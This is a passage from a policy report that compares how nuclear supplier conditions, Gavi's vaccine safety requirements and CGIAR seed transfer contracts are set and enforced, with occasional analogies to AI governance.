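India never joined the NPT and has nuclear weapons, so the 1992 rule barred most nuclear trade with it. The Bush administration wanted to change this, and in 2006 the US Congress passed a law that cleared the way for an agreement. In 2008 the Group agreed to allow exports to Indian sites under IAEA safeguards, though other Indian sites remained closed to inspectors. India later signed an additional protocol, which critics consider weak.

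The Bush administration had argued that the agreement would lead to sales of American reactors, but no US company has sold one to India since, according to the Arms Control Association. The exemption weakened a shared rule. It may also have made it harder for other members to object when China announced additional reactors for Pakistan two years later, although China might have gone ahead anyway.

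The United Arab Emirates accepted stricter terms at about the same time. The Bush administration signed a 123 agreement with it in January 2009, and the Obama administration reopened the talks and signed a revised version that May. The Emirates accepted the additional protocol and made a legally binding promise not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. It had no plants for either to give up, and it wanted to show that a country could run a large, modern nuclear programme without them, according to *Updating the ‘Atoms for Peace’ bargain for the new nuclear age* (Nephew and Bowen, 2025). It then bought its reactors from South Korea.

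The agreement also lets the Emirates ask for new terms if the United States gives a neighbour a better deal, so the conditions in the strictest 123 agreement may not last if Washington is more lenient elsewhere in the region.

The United States struggled to repeat this success. Taiwan accepted similar terms, probably in part because it needs American support against China. Vietnam refused to renounce enrichment, and its agreement entered into force in 2014 anyway. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that the United States insisted on full renunciation in talks with Jordan and Saudi Arabia because it thought the risks were greater in the Middle East, and that both sets of talks stalled. Nephew (2026), a former US official, writes in *Parsing Trump’s Decision to (Maybe) Give Uranium Enrichment to Saudi Arabia* that some saw judging each country separately as discrimination, and that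 it was hard to persuade the Saudis to accept limits that others had escaped.

### Saudi Arabia

Talks with Saudi Arabia lasted more than a decade. The Saudi government refused both the additional protocol and a ban on enrichment, and its leaders said publicly that they would match any Iranian bomb. In November 2025 the Trump administration told Congress that it would not require the protocol. The two governments signed a 123 agreement in July 2026.

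The agreement does not permit enrichment until the two governments complete a two-year joint study and then agree in writing. Any enrichment would be limited to 5 per cent, the normal level for reactor fuel, unless a further study supported going up to 20 per cent. Enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes most of the work needed to make bomb material. The United States has never transferred enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons.

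A bilateral safeguards agreement, which IAEA inspectors would carry out, takes the place of the protocol. Inspectors could enter a covered site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they were already there. But the agreement covers only sites where the two countries cooperate and, unlike the protocol, seems to give inspectors no right to visit undeclared sites. Washington might argue that this satisfies the Group's 2011 rule, which accepts "appropriate safeguards agreements" while a protocol is pending. That argument would be weak because Saudi Arabia has not promised to sign a protocol.

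Experts who have read the text disagree about how bad this is. One of the Center's contributors thinks the United States keeps an effective veto over enrichment, because the agreement essentially commits the Saudis to American companies. Another thinks the limited coverage could prove "a fatal flaw" if any other country supplied a facility. Both arguments depend on how strictly the agreement excludes competing suppliers. The public text allows any supplier that both governments approve, and two side letters remain secret.

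The day after the announcement, President Trump added that the deal was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. This condition isn't in the agreement. White House officials still insisted on it in December, according to *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf.

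In early December 2026, the Saudi nuclear agreement had not yet taken effect. Two Democratic senators had introduced a resolution in October to block it and expected a vote within days (Zengerle 2026, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*). Blocking it would in practice take a veto-proof majority. AGSI expected the agreement to take effect later that month, though the incoming Democratic Congress could make it harder to carry out.

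### Was competition to blame?

Supporters of the Saudi deal say strict terms send buyers to Russia or China. Spencer and Twyford, in *US-Saudi 123 Agreement Is Good for Energy Security, Nonproliferation, and Nuclear Safety*, argue that Saudi Arabia would "most definitely" have gone to one of them without an agreement. The United States is a weak competitor. Nephew and Bowen point out that the two newest American reactors, in Georgia, took more than twice the planned time and money, and that the builders of two more in South Carolina stopped after spending $9 billion. Russian and Chinese state companies can negotiate the reactor and the loan together, often on easier credit. This makes it hard for the United States to demand stricter conditions than its rivals do.

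Looser terms might not win the orders back. India got its exemption but bought no American reactors. Nephew thinks generous finance explains at least part of Russia's and China's success, and that non-proliferation terms may be a complication.

The argument also works better for reactors than for enrichment. Russia and China don't insist on the additional protocol when they sell a reactor, so competition may well explain why Washington gave it up. But neither country has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, despite their existing nuclear cooperation with it, and Menton finds little sign that they want to. Rosatom earns money by selling fuel for the lifetime of its reactors, so it has a commercial reason to keep customers from making their own. Washington offered Saudi Arabia a path to enrichment even though the kingdom had no obvious alternative supplier. The better explanation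 is probably that the administration wanted a rich ally's business and its goodwill during the conflict with Iran.

The Arms Control Association, by contrast, argues that common terms have raised the minimum conditions of supply, and that Washington should defend those terms if it fears being undercut. The terms have tightened since 1978, and 144 states now have an additional protocol. But the NPT already obliges nearly every buyer to accept full safeguards, so the 1992 rule mattered most for the few states outside the treaty. Two of those, India and Pakistan, obtained fuel or reactors through exceptions. Because the Group decides by consensus, its minimum conditions also stay close to what its least willing member already accepts.

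### What Bowen and Nephew propose

In 2021 Bowen suggested several ways to make the protocol a general condition of supply without losing the reluctant members. The Group could reuse the 2011 wording, which Argentina and Brazil already satisfy, though this would disrupt Chinese sales to Pakistan and Russian sales to Belarus. It could exempt existing contracts, which would protect those sales but invite more disputes like the one over Pakistan's extra reactors. Or it could set a deadline several years away to give governments time to bring a protocol into force. Bowen was willing to accept an imperfect rule because fifteen years of discussion had produced nothing.

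A deadline looks like the best of these, because suppliers have already stretched the exemption for old contracts and a fixed date is harder to stretch. But the Saudi agreement has weakened the case for all of them, because the United States had been asking other exporters to require the protocol and has now waived that requirement for its own customer.

Nephew and Bowen's 2025 proposals rely more on rewards, because they think the United States asks for more than its rivals and offers less. If a country renounces enrichment and reprocessing, the United States could finance up to 85 per cent of the cost of its first few reactors. It could also approve fuel exports for decades at a time, and join Britain and France in guaranteeing enrichment and reprocessing services at market prices. They admit that paying a country to give up enrichment and reprocessing might work only before it has built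 the plants. Some governments would presumably also take the money for giving up something they never wanted.

They also want the World Bank to support reactor projects only in countries with an additional protocol. The Bank doesn't sell reactors, so it wouldn't lose export orders by refusing, but it does want to make loans.

In 2026 Nephew added a sliding scale of conditions for Saudi Arabia. If Saudi Arabia gave up enrichment, the United States could accept lighter inspections and "black-box" the equipment, so the Saudis would get electricity without learning how the equipment works, much as users of a hosted AI model never see its weights. If Saudi Arabia insisted on enrichment, it would have to accept the protocol or an equally strong regional inspectorate. Nephew reasons that a power reactor is a slow route to a bomb, whereas centrifuges can switch to making weapons material at once.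 The conditions get stricter as the technology gets more dangerous, but a buyer with other suppliers could still refuse the stricter ones.

### Which conditions held

| Condition | Did the exporters agree on it? | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on all facilities | Yes, from 1992 | The norm, with exceptions for India and Pakistan |
| Additional protocol for enrichment and reprocessing exports | Yes, from 2011, with an alternative | The Saudi agreement could lead to an export without a protocol |
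| Additional protocol for all nuclear exports | No, mainly US policy | Most US partners have one, but Washington waived it for Saudi Arabia |
| No enrichment or reprocessing at all | No, US policy in some cases | Accepted by the Emirates and Taiwan |

Agreement among suppliers was the main reason conditions survived. Safeguards on all facilities lasted through decades of competition because every major exporter asked for them. Whether a buyer accepted demands that only the United States made depended on what that buyer wanted from Washington.

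The number of suppliers matters mainly when they disagree about conditions, as AI companies may. The United Arab Emirates could choose among several reactor sellers but accepted the strictest terms because it wanted the reputation that came with them. Saudi Arabia wanted to keep its options open, and having several sellers to choose from helped it refuse those terms.

Suppliers may waive even an agreed condition for a strategically important buyer. The whole Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India, and the United States pushed for it although it had promoted strict terms elsewhere. In the Saudi case, the United States made concessions on enrichment, where it faced the least competition. Common minimum conditions therefore have to bind the strongest supplier as well as the most lenient one.

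## How does Gavi impose vaccine safety rules without being a regulator?

Gavi enforces safety mainly by refusing to pay for vaccines that other bodies have not cleared. It has no factory inspectors and no legal power to approve or ban a vaccine, but it pays for much of the supply to poor countries, so manufacturers who sell there have to meet its terms. A country buying a reactor, by contrast, can favour the seller with the loosest terms.

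### What Gavi is

Gavi began work in 2000 as a partnership of governments, UN agencies, the Gates Foundation and the vaccine industry. It collects money from donors and spends about $1.7 billion a year on vaccines and their delivery, according to *The Trump Administration’s Foreign Aid Review* (2025), a fact sheet from the American health policy organisation KFF. Countries with low enough incomes qualify for support, and 56 did in 2026. Each pays part of the cost of its vaccines on a sliding scale, and 19 have so far become too wealthy to qualify.

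UNICEF, the UN children's agency, usually buys vaccines for Gavi. In October 2026 the two announced a deal to cut the price of the malaria vaccine RTS,S by about 40 per cent. UNICEF carried out the deal and Gavi backed it financially.

The Board that decides what Gavi funds includes sellers and recipients of vaccines, as well as the World Health Organization (WHO), whose safety assessments Gavi relies on. The Board has traditionally had 28 seats. WHO, UNICEF, the World Bank and the Gates Foundation each hold a permanent seat. Donor and recipient governments have five each. The vaccine industry has two, one for companies in rich countries and one for companies in developing countries, while research institutes and civil society have one each. Nine members are independent individuals, and the chief executive has a non-voting seat.

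Gavi measures its success by how far vaccines spread. In July 2026 the Board kept its targets for 2026 to 2030, which include reaching 500 million children and preventing 8 to 9 million deaths (Gavi, 2026). In November Gavi's chief executive, Sania Nishtar, wrote that it would deliver more than a billion doses that year with a third fewer staff. The number of doses delivered doesn't reflect harm, but the number of deaths prevented partly does. Avoiding a safety scandal is also in Gavi's own interest, because one would make parents less willing to accept other vaccines.

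### Who can stop a vaccine?

The British company GSK makes RTS,S, the first licensed malaria vaccine. Several bodies could have stopped it before it reached African clinics, and some can still stop it.

| Decision | Who makes it | What happened with RTS,S |
|---|---|---|
| Is it good enough to authorise? | Medicines regulators, including each recipient country's own | The European Medicines Agency gave a favourable opinion in 2015; Ghana, Kenya and Malawi authorised it for pilot areas in 2018 |
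| Should countries use it, and for which children? | WHO, on expert advice | Pilots first, then a recommendation for wide use in October 2021 |
| Will Gavi pay? | Gavi's Board | Yes, in December 2021 |
| Can UN agencies buy it? | WHO, through prequalification | Yes, from July 2022 |
| Will this country use it? | The health ministry | Each ministry applies for support and plans its own rollout |
| Is it harming anyone? | National regulators, with help from WHO | Monitoring continues after launch |

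*Prequalification* is WHO's review of a vaccine's quality, safety and efficacy for UN buyers. WHO staff study the manufacturer's data, test samples and inspect the factory. They also need a competent regulator in the producing country, because WHO cannot monitor production every day.

Gavi generally pays only for vaccines that WHO has prequalified. It makes exceptions in emergencies, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, when it accepted WHO's faster emergency listing. A company that skips prequalification can still sell wherever a national regulator allows it, but it gives up the UN market. In 2010 WHO took Shan5, a five-in-one childhood vaccine from the Indian company Shantha, off its prequalified list after white sediment appeared in vials. Shantha lost its UNICEF business, and WHO did not readmit the vaccine until 2014.

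Health ministries can also stop a vaccine that has passed every earlier check. Vietnam suspended Quinvaxem, another five-in-one vaccine, in 2013 after several infants died, and resumed its use later that year when a review found no link to the deaths.

Routine monitoring is the weakest safeguard because it depends on a nurse or parent suspecting the vaccine, knowing where to report the harm and taking the trouble to do so. *Assessing safety in the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine implementation programme* (Schellenberg, Hamel and colleagues, 2026) found that most reports of adverse events during the malaria pilots came from the areas around the study hospitals and GSK's own study, although many more children lived elsewhere. Harm in districts without such studies could easily go unreported.

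Routine reports can also raise false alarms. Children receive most doses of RTS,S at ages when they get no other vaccine. If a seven-month-old in a district using RTS,S happens to catch meningitis, a nurse may report it as a possible side effect. In a district without RTS,S, a child that age would probably have had no recent injection, so a nurse would be unlikely to report the same illness. Comparing reports between the districts would make the vaccine look dangerous even if it were harmless.

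### The malaria vaccine pilots

GSK's large trial of RTS,S ran from 2009 to 2014 at 11 research centres in seven African countries. Researchers divided 8,922 children aged 5 to 17 months and 6,537 younger infants into three equal groups. One group received four doses of RTS,S, one received three, and a control group received other vaccines. Three doses cut malaria cases among the older children by 56 per cent over a year.

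*Safety profile of the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine in infants and children* reported more worrying safety data. Among the older children, 21 in the two RTS,S groups developed meningitis, compared with one in the control group, which was half their combined size. In the same age group, 43 children in the RTS,S groups and 10 in the control group developed cerebral malaria, a severe form that affects the brain. Among girls of all ages, 2.4 per cent of those who received RTS,S died, compared with 1.3 per cent of the controls.

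Chance was a plausible explanation. The cases did not cluster after the injections, the infants showed no excess of meningitis or cerebral malaria, and the researchers had not planned to compare deaths by sex. The gap in girls' deaths may also have come from unusually few deaths in the control group. But nobody could rule out harm. Klein, Shann and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *RTS,S Malaria Vaccine and Increased Mortality in Girls* that the vaccine had not reduced overall mortality despite preventing malaria.

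WHO asked for large pilots within ordinary immunisation programmes before deciding whether to recommend the vaccine for general use. Its advisers agreed early on that wider use would require that the three warning signs did not reappear and that the data on severe malaria and deaths were consistent with a benefit.

#### How the pilots worked

Health ministries in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi divided the pilot regions into 158 areas of about 100,000 people each. They chose half at random to start vaccinating in 2019, and the rest waited. Eighteen hospitals tested admitted children for meningitis and malaria, and village reporters recorded child deaths throughout the pilot regions. GSK ran a separate study elsewhere in the three countries, which followed about 65,000 children, some of them enrolled before vaccination began. An independent board reviewed all the safety data every six months.

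*Feasibility, safety, and impact of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine* (Asante, Mathanga and colleagues, 2024) reports an evaluation that compared areas rather than vaccinated and unvaccinated children. Parents who bring a child for every dose may differ in other ways, such as using bed nets more, and comparing areas avoids most of the resulting bias.

The researchers also corrected for differences between the areas by counting deaths among children who were too old or too young for the vaccine. Among these children, 4,419 died in the vaccinating areas and 4,031 in the waiting areas, so the vaccinating areas had more deaths, or recorded more of them, for reasons unrelated to RTS,S. Among children of the right age for at least one dose, deaths were nearly equal, with 2,386 in the vaccinating areas and 2,362 in the waiting areas. Dividing deaths in the eligible group by deaths in the ineligible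 group gives 0.54 for the vaccinating areas and 0.59 for the waiting areas. The ratio between those is about 0.92, or 8 per cent fewer deaths than expected. The published figure, which weights the three countries separately, is 0.93.

#### What the researchers found

By the end of April 2021, 652,673 children had received at least one dose and 494,745 had received three. In the results below, a ratio of 1 means no difference, and the interval in brackets is the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well.

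| Warning sign in the earlier trial | Ratio in the pilots after two years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More meningitis | 0.63 (0.22 to 1.79) | Does not fit the earlier excess |
| More cerebral malaria | 1.03 (0.61 to 1.74) | No excess seen, but the data could not rule one out |
| More deaths among girls | 1.03 (0.88 to 1.21), girls compared with boys | Does not fit the earlier excess |

About a quarter of eligible children in the vaccinating areas never had a dose, which would make any harm look smaller in these figures. The researchers had allowed for this when they calculated how many cases they needed. For cerebral malaria, the uncertainty was still too large, partly because hospitals struggled to rule out other brain diseases. WHO's advisers had required only that the warning signs not reappear, so this uncertainty did not block the recommendation.

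The benefits were clearer. Among children old enough for three doses, hospital admissions for severe malaria fell by 32 per cent and deaths from all causes except injury by 9 per cent. The four-year evaluation, published in May 2026, found that child deaths fell by 13 per cent. Severe malaria admissions fell by less over the four years, at 22 per cent, according to *Status of Malaria Vaccine Introduction*. *Major study confirms impact of the malaria vaccine* (Joi, 2026) notes that only 71 per cent of children had received three doses and 40 per cent had received the fourth.

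#### When the money came

WHO recommended wider use of the RTS,S malaria vaccine on 6 October 2021. The Global Fund (2021), which had helped to pay for the pilots, said at the time that Gavi and others would consider "whether and how" to finance a programme. On 2 December, Gavi's Board approved $155.7 million for 2022 to 2025 (Gavi, 2021). Gavi had already taken one financial risk in August, when it joined a deal to keep GSK producing the vaccine's main ingredient while WHO decided.

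Gavi, the Global Fund and Unitaid, another health funder, paid for the evaluation but had no part in its design, analysis or reporting. It was also fairly easy for Gavi to hold back the money, because it had no existing programme to suspend and no recipient government to accuse of anything.

About six years passed between the European opinion and WHO's recommendation. The pilots took only about two of those years, and most of the rest was spent agreeing, funding and preparing them. Malaria killed about 619,000 people in 2021, most of them young children in sub-Saharan Africa. Starting the pilots sooner would have saved lives, though perhaps fewer than the death toll might lead one to think, because researchers still expected supply to fall far short of demand for years after the recommendation. The delay is a better reason to organise the pilots sooner than to skip them.

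### COVAX and the duty to protect manufacturers

During the pandemic, Gavi, WHO and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, set up COVAX to buy COVID-19 vaccines for many countries at once. Donors paid for doses for 92 lower-income economies, and UNICEF led the delivery.

The manufacturers had developed the vaccines quickly and did not want to pay for rare injuries that trials had been too small to detect. Before receiving doses, each of these governments had to sign an *indemnity*, a promise to cover, with narrow exceptions, a manufacturer's legal costs and damages if people sued over injuries. The governments took on most of the financial risk, although they had the least influence over the vaccines' quality.

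People who were harmed needed another way to get compensation, so WHO set up a no-fault programme in 2021. In the 92 economies, people with a serious lasting injury and the families of people who died could claim a lump sum if they showed a link to the vaccine or the injection. They didn't have to prove that the manufacturer had made a mistake. A small charge on each donor-funded dose paid for the programme, and anyone who accepted the money gave up other claims over the injury.

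COVAX enforced the indemnity more strictly than many alliances enforce safety conditions, because a government that refused to sign it got no doses. Some manufacturers would not supply aid groups without the same protection, which delayed vaccination for refugees and others outside any government's reach.

Rich countries gave manufacturers similar protection, and without the indemnity COVAX would probably have had far fewer doses to share. The manufacturers still had to satisfy WHO's reviewers. But the indemnity removed much of the fear of lawsuits, which normally gives companies another reason to be careful. The compensation scheme paid some of the injured, but it did not restore that incentive because the manufacturers did not fund it.

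### The dispute over thimerosal

The United States had provided about 13 per cent of Gavi's funding since 2000. On 25 June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr, the US health secretary, said in a video that the country would provide no more. Reuters' *Global vaccine group Gavi secures $9 billion after funding summit* (2025) reported that Kennedy accused Gavi of ignoring vaccine safety but cited no evidence. In the video he also objected to Gavi's support for COVID-19 vaccination in pregnancy and accused it of helping WHO to stifle dissent, according to a discussion at CSIS, a Washington think tank.

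Kennedy also cited a 2017 study from Guinea-Bissau in which girls who had received an older diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine died more often than unvaccinated children. Two of the study's researchers, Peter Aaby and Christine Benn, also signed the 2016 editorial about RTS,S and girls' deaths. WHO responded to the RTS,S concern by requiring a randomised evaluation before wider use, whereas Kennedy responded to the concern about the older vaccine by stopping funding.

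#### What the United States asked for

The condition became more specific in January 2026. American officials told Gavi to plan the removal of all vaccines containing *thimerosal*, a mercury-based preservative, and withheld new money until it did, according to Reuters' *US conditions funding to global vaccine group on dropping mercury-based preservative* (2026). Anti-vaccine groups, including one that Kennedy founded, have long claimed that thimerosal causes autism.

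The administration's official argument was that poor countries should have the same standard as the United States and Europe, which removed the mercury-based preservative thimerosal from most childhood vaccines about 25 years ago. It later added that the newer mercury-free vaccines protect against more diseases or strains, which is a reasonable basis for preferring them whether or not thimerosal is harmful.

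The evidence does not support the claim that thimerosal in vaccines is harmful. In November 2025, WHO's vaccine safety committee reviewed 31 studies on vaccines, including vaccines containing thimerosal, and again found no causal link with autism, according to UN News' *WHO expert group reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism* (2025). Health Policy Watch's *US Freezes All Funds to Gavi Over Vaccine Preservative Thimerosal* reports that even the US Food and Drug Administration had described the preservative as having a long record of safe use.

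Thimerosal also protects vaccines from contamination. A health worker who draws ten doses from one vial puts a needle through the stopper ten times, and the preservative kills bacteria and fungi that get in. Rich countries could drop it because they mostly use single-dose containers, which cost more and are harder to distribute. Banning thimerosal before replacements were ready could therefore lead to contaminated vials or fewer vaccinated children.

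Gavi replied that any change would need a decision by its Board, guided by scientific consensus. Its position was weak because other rich donors were also cutting their contributions. The United States had lost its Board seat when it stopped paying, so American officials were pressing from outside the Board.

#### The settlement

In May 2026 Nishtar said that Gavi was moving away from vaccines with the preservative. Senators from both parties pressed the administration to release money Congress had already approved, and on 29 July it released all $600 million for 2025 and 2026.

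In the joint announcement from the US health department (HHS) and the State Department, Gavi committed to "make every effort" to replace four groups of vaccines, including the meningitis A vaccine and the five-in-one childhood vaccine. A six-in-one that adds polio would replace the five-in-one. The commitment has no dates, and it depends on Gavi's Board, the recipient countries and the manufacturers' capacity. Like the promise to "endeavour" in Iran's 1988 fuel agreement, it is hard to breach.

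Gavi had already begun to support the six-in-one vaccine and a broader meningitis vaccine in 2023. *Gavi Welcomes Restoration of US Funding* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports Gavi's explanation that a lack of money had slowed the change. About 14 per cent of Gavi's vaccines contain thimerosal. The administration could present the deal as a safety victory, while Gavi had promised to pursue a policy it already favoured, at a pace it could defend.

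Other terms may matter more. The United States will not let its money reach WHO through Gavi, but this has little direct effect because Gavi will spend the American money on vaccines and pay WHO from other donors' contributions. However, the reforms the two departments listed also include a new partnership framework that reduces Gavi's funding for WHO and other partners. Gavi also agreed to set up a unit in its own secretariat to review vaccine science, including safety.

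By late 2026 Gavi listed the full $600 million as provided. It still had financial problems, and the US administration had said future support would depend on progress with the reforms. In July the United States said it expected to regain its Board seat, which would let it vote on the changes it had demanded.

### Two safety conditions compared

Prequalification is more binding than the safety condition in the IAEA's standard contract. No general law requires it, but purchase contracts make it legally binding on manufacturers. WHO's own reviewers and inspectors check compliance, and a manufacturer that fails can lose orders, as Shantha did. WHO, which has no stake in the sale, decides whether to delist a vaccine. It is only partly independent, since it campaigns for vaccination, sits on Gavi's Board and receives money from Gavi. Still, Gavi can't keep a failing vaccine on the list to meet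 its own targets. An AI alliance could copy this arrangement only if a competent outside certifier existed.

Recipient governments face much weaker checks. They are supposed to monitor side effects, but the pilots showed that routine reporting picks up few of them. Gavi could stop supplying a country that neglected monitoring, but it has good reason not to, because children would then go without vaccines.

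The thimerosal condition does worse on the first question, because Gavi promised only to try. American officials will check progress themselves, and the penalty, losing future funding, is large. The condition does surprisingly well on the fourth question, because the officials who decide gain nothing from a higher count of vaccinated children.

Kennedy's independence from Gavi's promotion mandate did not make the rule a good one. He had long opposed thimerosal and could withhold the money without persuading any expert committee. Prequalification separates the safety judgement from the funding much better, because WHO reviews the evidence and Gavi pays.

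Gavi's new safety unit could blur that separation. The unit may only help staff keep up with research. But if it reached a different conclusion from WHO about a vaccine's safety, Gavi would have to choose which to follow, with a major donor awaiting the decision.

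## What duties travel with the seeds that CGIAR shares?

A dose of vaccine can be used only once, but a breeder who receives a packet of seed can grow more of it indefinitely. CGIAR, the network of publicly funded crop research centres, cannot cut off a breeder who is already growing the plants. Any lasting duty therefore has to come from the contract that goes with the seed.

Governments, foundations and international agencies set up CGIAR in 1971 to finance centres such as the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines, founded in 1960. The centres breed new crop varieties and run genebanks, which keep seed from traditional varieties and wild relatives in cold storage. Breeders request these samples because an obscure plant may resist a disease that ruins modern crops. CGIAR's mandate is to promote the use of this material, and its centres have little reason to refuse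 a request.

### The contract in the packet

The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture (ITPGRFA), adopted in 2001, created a shared pool of 35 groups of food crops and 29 forage species. The treaty now has 155 parties. Suppliers must provide seed from the pool quickly, and free or at minimal cost. In return, recipients accept the fixed terms of the treaty's *Standard Material Transfer Agreement* (2006), which CGIAR centres also use for crops outside the pool. Recipients can accept by signing the agreement, clicking a box on a website or opening a packet that has the terms inside.

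The recipient may use the seed only for research, breeding and training for food and agriculture, so a drug company cannot order seed for use in drug research. The recipient must share research results that are not confidential. It may not claim patents or other rights that limit access to the material, or to its "genetic parts or components", in the form received. It may patent a new plant bred from the material, at least in some circumstances, because the contract sets a price for doing so.

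A company must pay when it sells a new variety that contains the material and stops others from using that variety for further breeding. It owes 1.1 per cent of sales after a 30 per cent deduction, or 0.77 per cent of total sales. For example, a company that crosses a genebank wheat into its own lines, patents the result and sells $10 million of the seed in a year owes $77,000. If it relies instead on plant breeders' rights, a weaker protection that normally lets rivals breed from the variety, it owes nothing, although the contract encourages a voluntary payment.

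The company can also choose in advance to pay 0.5 per cent on all its wheat seed sales, whether or not the seed is patented or contains genebank material. With total wheat sales of $30 million, that would cost $150,000. This option is cheaper only if patented varieties make up more than about 65 per cent of the company's wheat sales, so few companies have a financial reason to choose it.

A recipient who passes the original sample to someone else must do so under a new copy of the same contract and notify the treaty's Governing Body, which includes all the parties. After that, the first recipient has no responsibility for what the second one does. The same rules apply to unfinished breeding lines, but a farmer who buys the finished variety signs nothing under the treaty. The duties are easy to accept because no recipient has to police the next one. But if one recipient hands over seed without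 the contract, the next has promised nothing. The same gap could appear wherever AI models pass through a chain of companies.

### An enforcer that did not sign

If a company sells a patented wheat and does not make the payment it owes, the genebank that supplied the sample loses nothing, because the money would have gone to the treaty's Benefit-sharing Fund. The fund supports farming projects in developing countries, but the farmers who lose out are not parties to the contract and would have trouble suing to enforce it.

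The treaty's negotiators dealt with this by naming the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) as *third-party beneficiary*, an outsider with rights under the contract. FAO can ask both sides for information and plant samples, and it can start a dispute. It doesn't need the genebank's or the company's agreement to do either. The parties must first try to negotiate and may then try mediation. If these fail, an arbitrator can make a binding ruling.

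FAO has apparently never started a dispute. It depends largely on others to report breaches, and the *Report on the Operations of the Third Party Beneficiary* (2023) records that nobody had reported one since the treaty's 2022 session. FAO's only significant direct cost for the work in 2023 was $5,832 for hosting a computer server. Its reserve was $283,280, which would not pay for much arbitration against a large seed company, and FAO cannot take on liabilities beyond that sum. Its legal committee approved mediation rules partly because they protect the organisation's immunity from courts and limit its financial exposure.

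The first serious test came in November 2025, when ProSpecieRara (2025), a Swiss seed conservation group, and the charity Oxfam wrote to FAO asking it to open disputes over four families of patents held or sought by five companies. Three concern lettuce and one concerns spinach, all with mildew resistance that breeders found in wild plants from the Dutch national genebank. That genebank is outside CGIAR but uses the same contract.

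The dispute is about what "in the form received" means. A company can argue that it patented a new cultivated lettuce and left the wild plant available to everyone. ProSpecieRara and Oxfam argue that the patents cover any cultivated lettuce carrying the trait, so another breeder who orders the same wild plant can no longer use the trait that makes it valuable. Their case looks strongest for one Syngenta application, which claims lettuce carrying a sequence found in a specific numbered genebank sample. But the contract's charge on restricted varieties implies that its drafters expected some patents on descendants of the seed, so the letter's reading may be too broad.

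The evidence also varies between the cases. The Dutch genebank confirmed that every company had obtained the relevant sample under the contract at least once. A company might still argue that it made its invention from seed it acquired before the contract existed. The Japanese company Sakata would find this difficult to argue, because its patent application states that it got the spinach from the genebank in 2013.

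Outsiders can rarely check this, because patent offices don't record whether an invention used seed from the treaty's pool. CGIAR's *Patent Landscape Report on Inventions Based on Plant Genetic Resources* (2025) found 399 original patent filings that could limit further breeding with the plants behind them. It could not determine how many of those plants came from the pool. It suggested that inventors disclose this in a searchable form.

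### Little money and no reform

By May 2025 the Benefit-sharing Fund had received about $36.9 million, according to FAO's *Development of the Funding Target for the BSF* (2025). Governments gave 90 per cent, with Norway and Italy contributing the most. Users of the seed paid 2.2 per cent, or $824,680. One user paid $218, and Nunhems, a Dutch vegetable seed company, paid $732,301.

Even if every user had paid the lower rate of 0.5 per cent, $824,680 would correspond to only about $165 million of seed sales over 19 years, while the world seed market is worth tens of billions of dollars a year. Some of the shortfall is legal, because new varieties take many years to reach the market and companies usually owe nothing on a variety that other breeders can use. Companies may also have failed to pay, but this is hard to check because they report their own sales and nobody publishes a list of varieties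 that should have triggered payment. Nunhems, the best-known payer, is also a co-applicant on one of the lettuce patents in the ProSpecieRara letter, so it may be in breach of another term.

Treaty members began talks in 2013 on raising these payments. The talks ended without agreement at a meeting in Lima, after 14 working group sessions, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–29 November 2025* (2025). Many developing countries wanted every user to pay a subscription. Many richer countries wanted to keep the option of paying per product and to add more crops to the pool, which they thought would attract more users. Developing countries asked why they should contribute more plants when the first ones had earned so little.

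The other big disagreement was over genetic data. A laboratory can read a plant's DNA sequence from a database and use the information without ordering any seed, so it never accepts the contract that comes with it. Developing countries wanted mandatory payments for this use, while some richer countries argued that the treaty does not cover data.

On the last evening, the chair proposed adopting a revised contract and leaving the payment rates for the next session. Many developing countries objected that they had received a complex legal text late and only in English. The treaty's rules require consensus, so the proposal failed and the 2006 terms still apply. A participant interviewed in Seed World's *She’s in a League of Her Own* called the result "a full stop", while Bhutan's National Biodiversity Centre described the item as deferred for more discussion.

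On paper, the seed contract does well on the four questions. The duties have legal force, and an arbitrator could make a breach expensive. FAO is fairly independent because it earns nothing from seed distribution, though it takes direction from a Governing Body that wants companies to keep using the pool. Checking is the main weakness. In Lima, Morocco proposed that the treaty's staff confidentially collect information on seed transfers for the Governing Body, but delegates dropped the clause after Canada objected.

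### Who stops a diseased or modified seed?

The duties described so far mostly concern fairness, such as who may own a plant's traits and who shares the profit. A recipient could meet all of them and still spread a crop disease. The contract deals with safety in one article, which mainly limits the provider's liability. The provider gives no warranty that the material is safe. It vouches for the seed's health only to the extent stated in an attached plant-health certificate, and the recipient "assumes full responsibility" for obeying its own country's quarantine and biosafety rules.

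Governments already regulate seed imports under a separate system. The International Plant Protection Convention, first agreed in 1951, sets out how an exporting country's plant-health authority certifies a shipment against the importing country's requirements. Border officials can then reject, treat or destroy the shipment. CGIAR centres also run their own germplasm health units, which inspect the parent plants, test seed for fungi, viruses and other pests, and discard infected lots. In a 2021 review, Lava Kumar and colleagues, who work in these units, estimated that the centres send about 100,000 samples a year to between 90 and 100 countries.

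Wheat blast, a fungal disease long confined to South America, appeared in Bangladesh in 2016 and affected about 15,000 hectares. Researchers matched the fungus to South American strains and suspected that it arrived in imported grain. Such grain moves through ordinary trade, which carries far more seed than genebanks do, so careful checks on CGIAR's packets close only one of the routes by which disease can spread.

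Plant-health rules meet the four-part test better than anything in the seed contract. They are law, government officials check compliance, and a failed health test stops the shipment before any harm occurs. The importing country's inspectors gain nothing when CGIAR distributes more seed. Although the health units belong to the CGIAR centres that distribute the seed, a centre that exported a disease would no longer be welcome abroad, so its interest in distributing seed gives it a reason to test carefully. But inspectors can look only for pests they know about, and poorer countries often lack the laboratories to do this properly.

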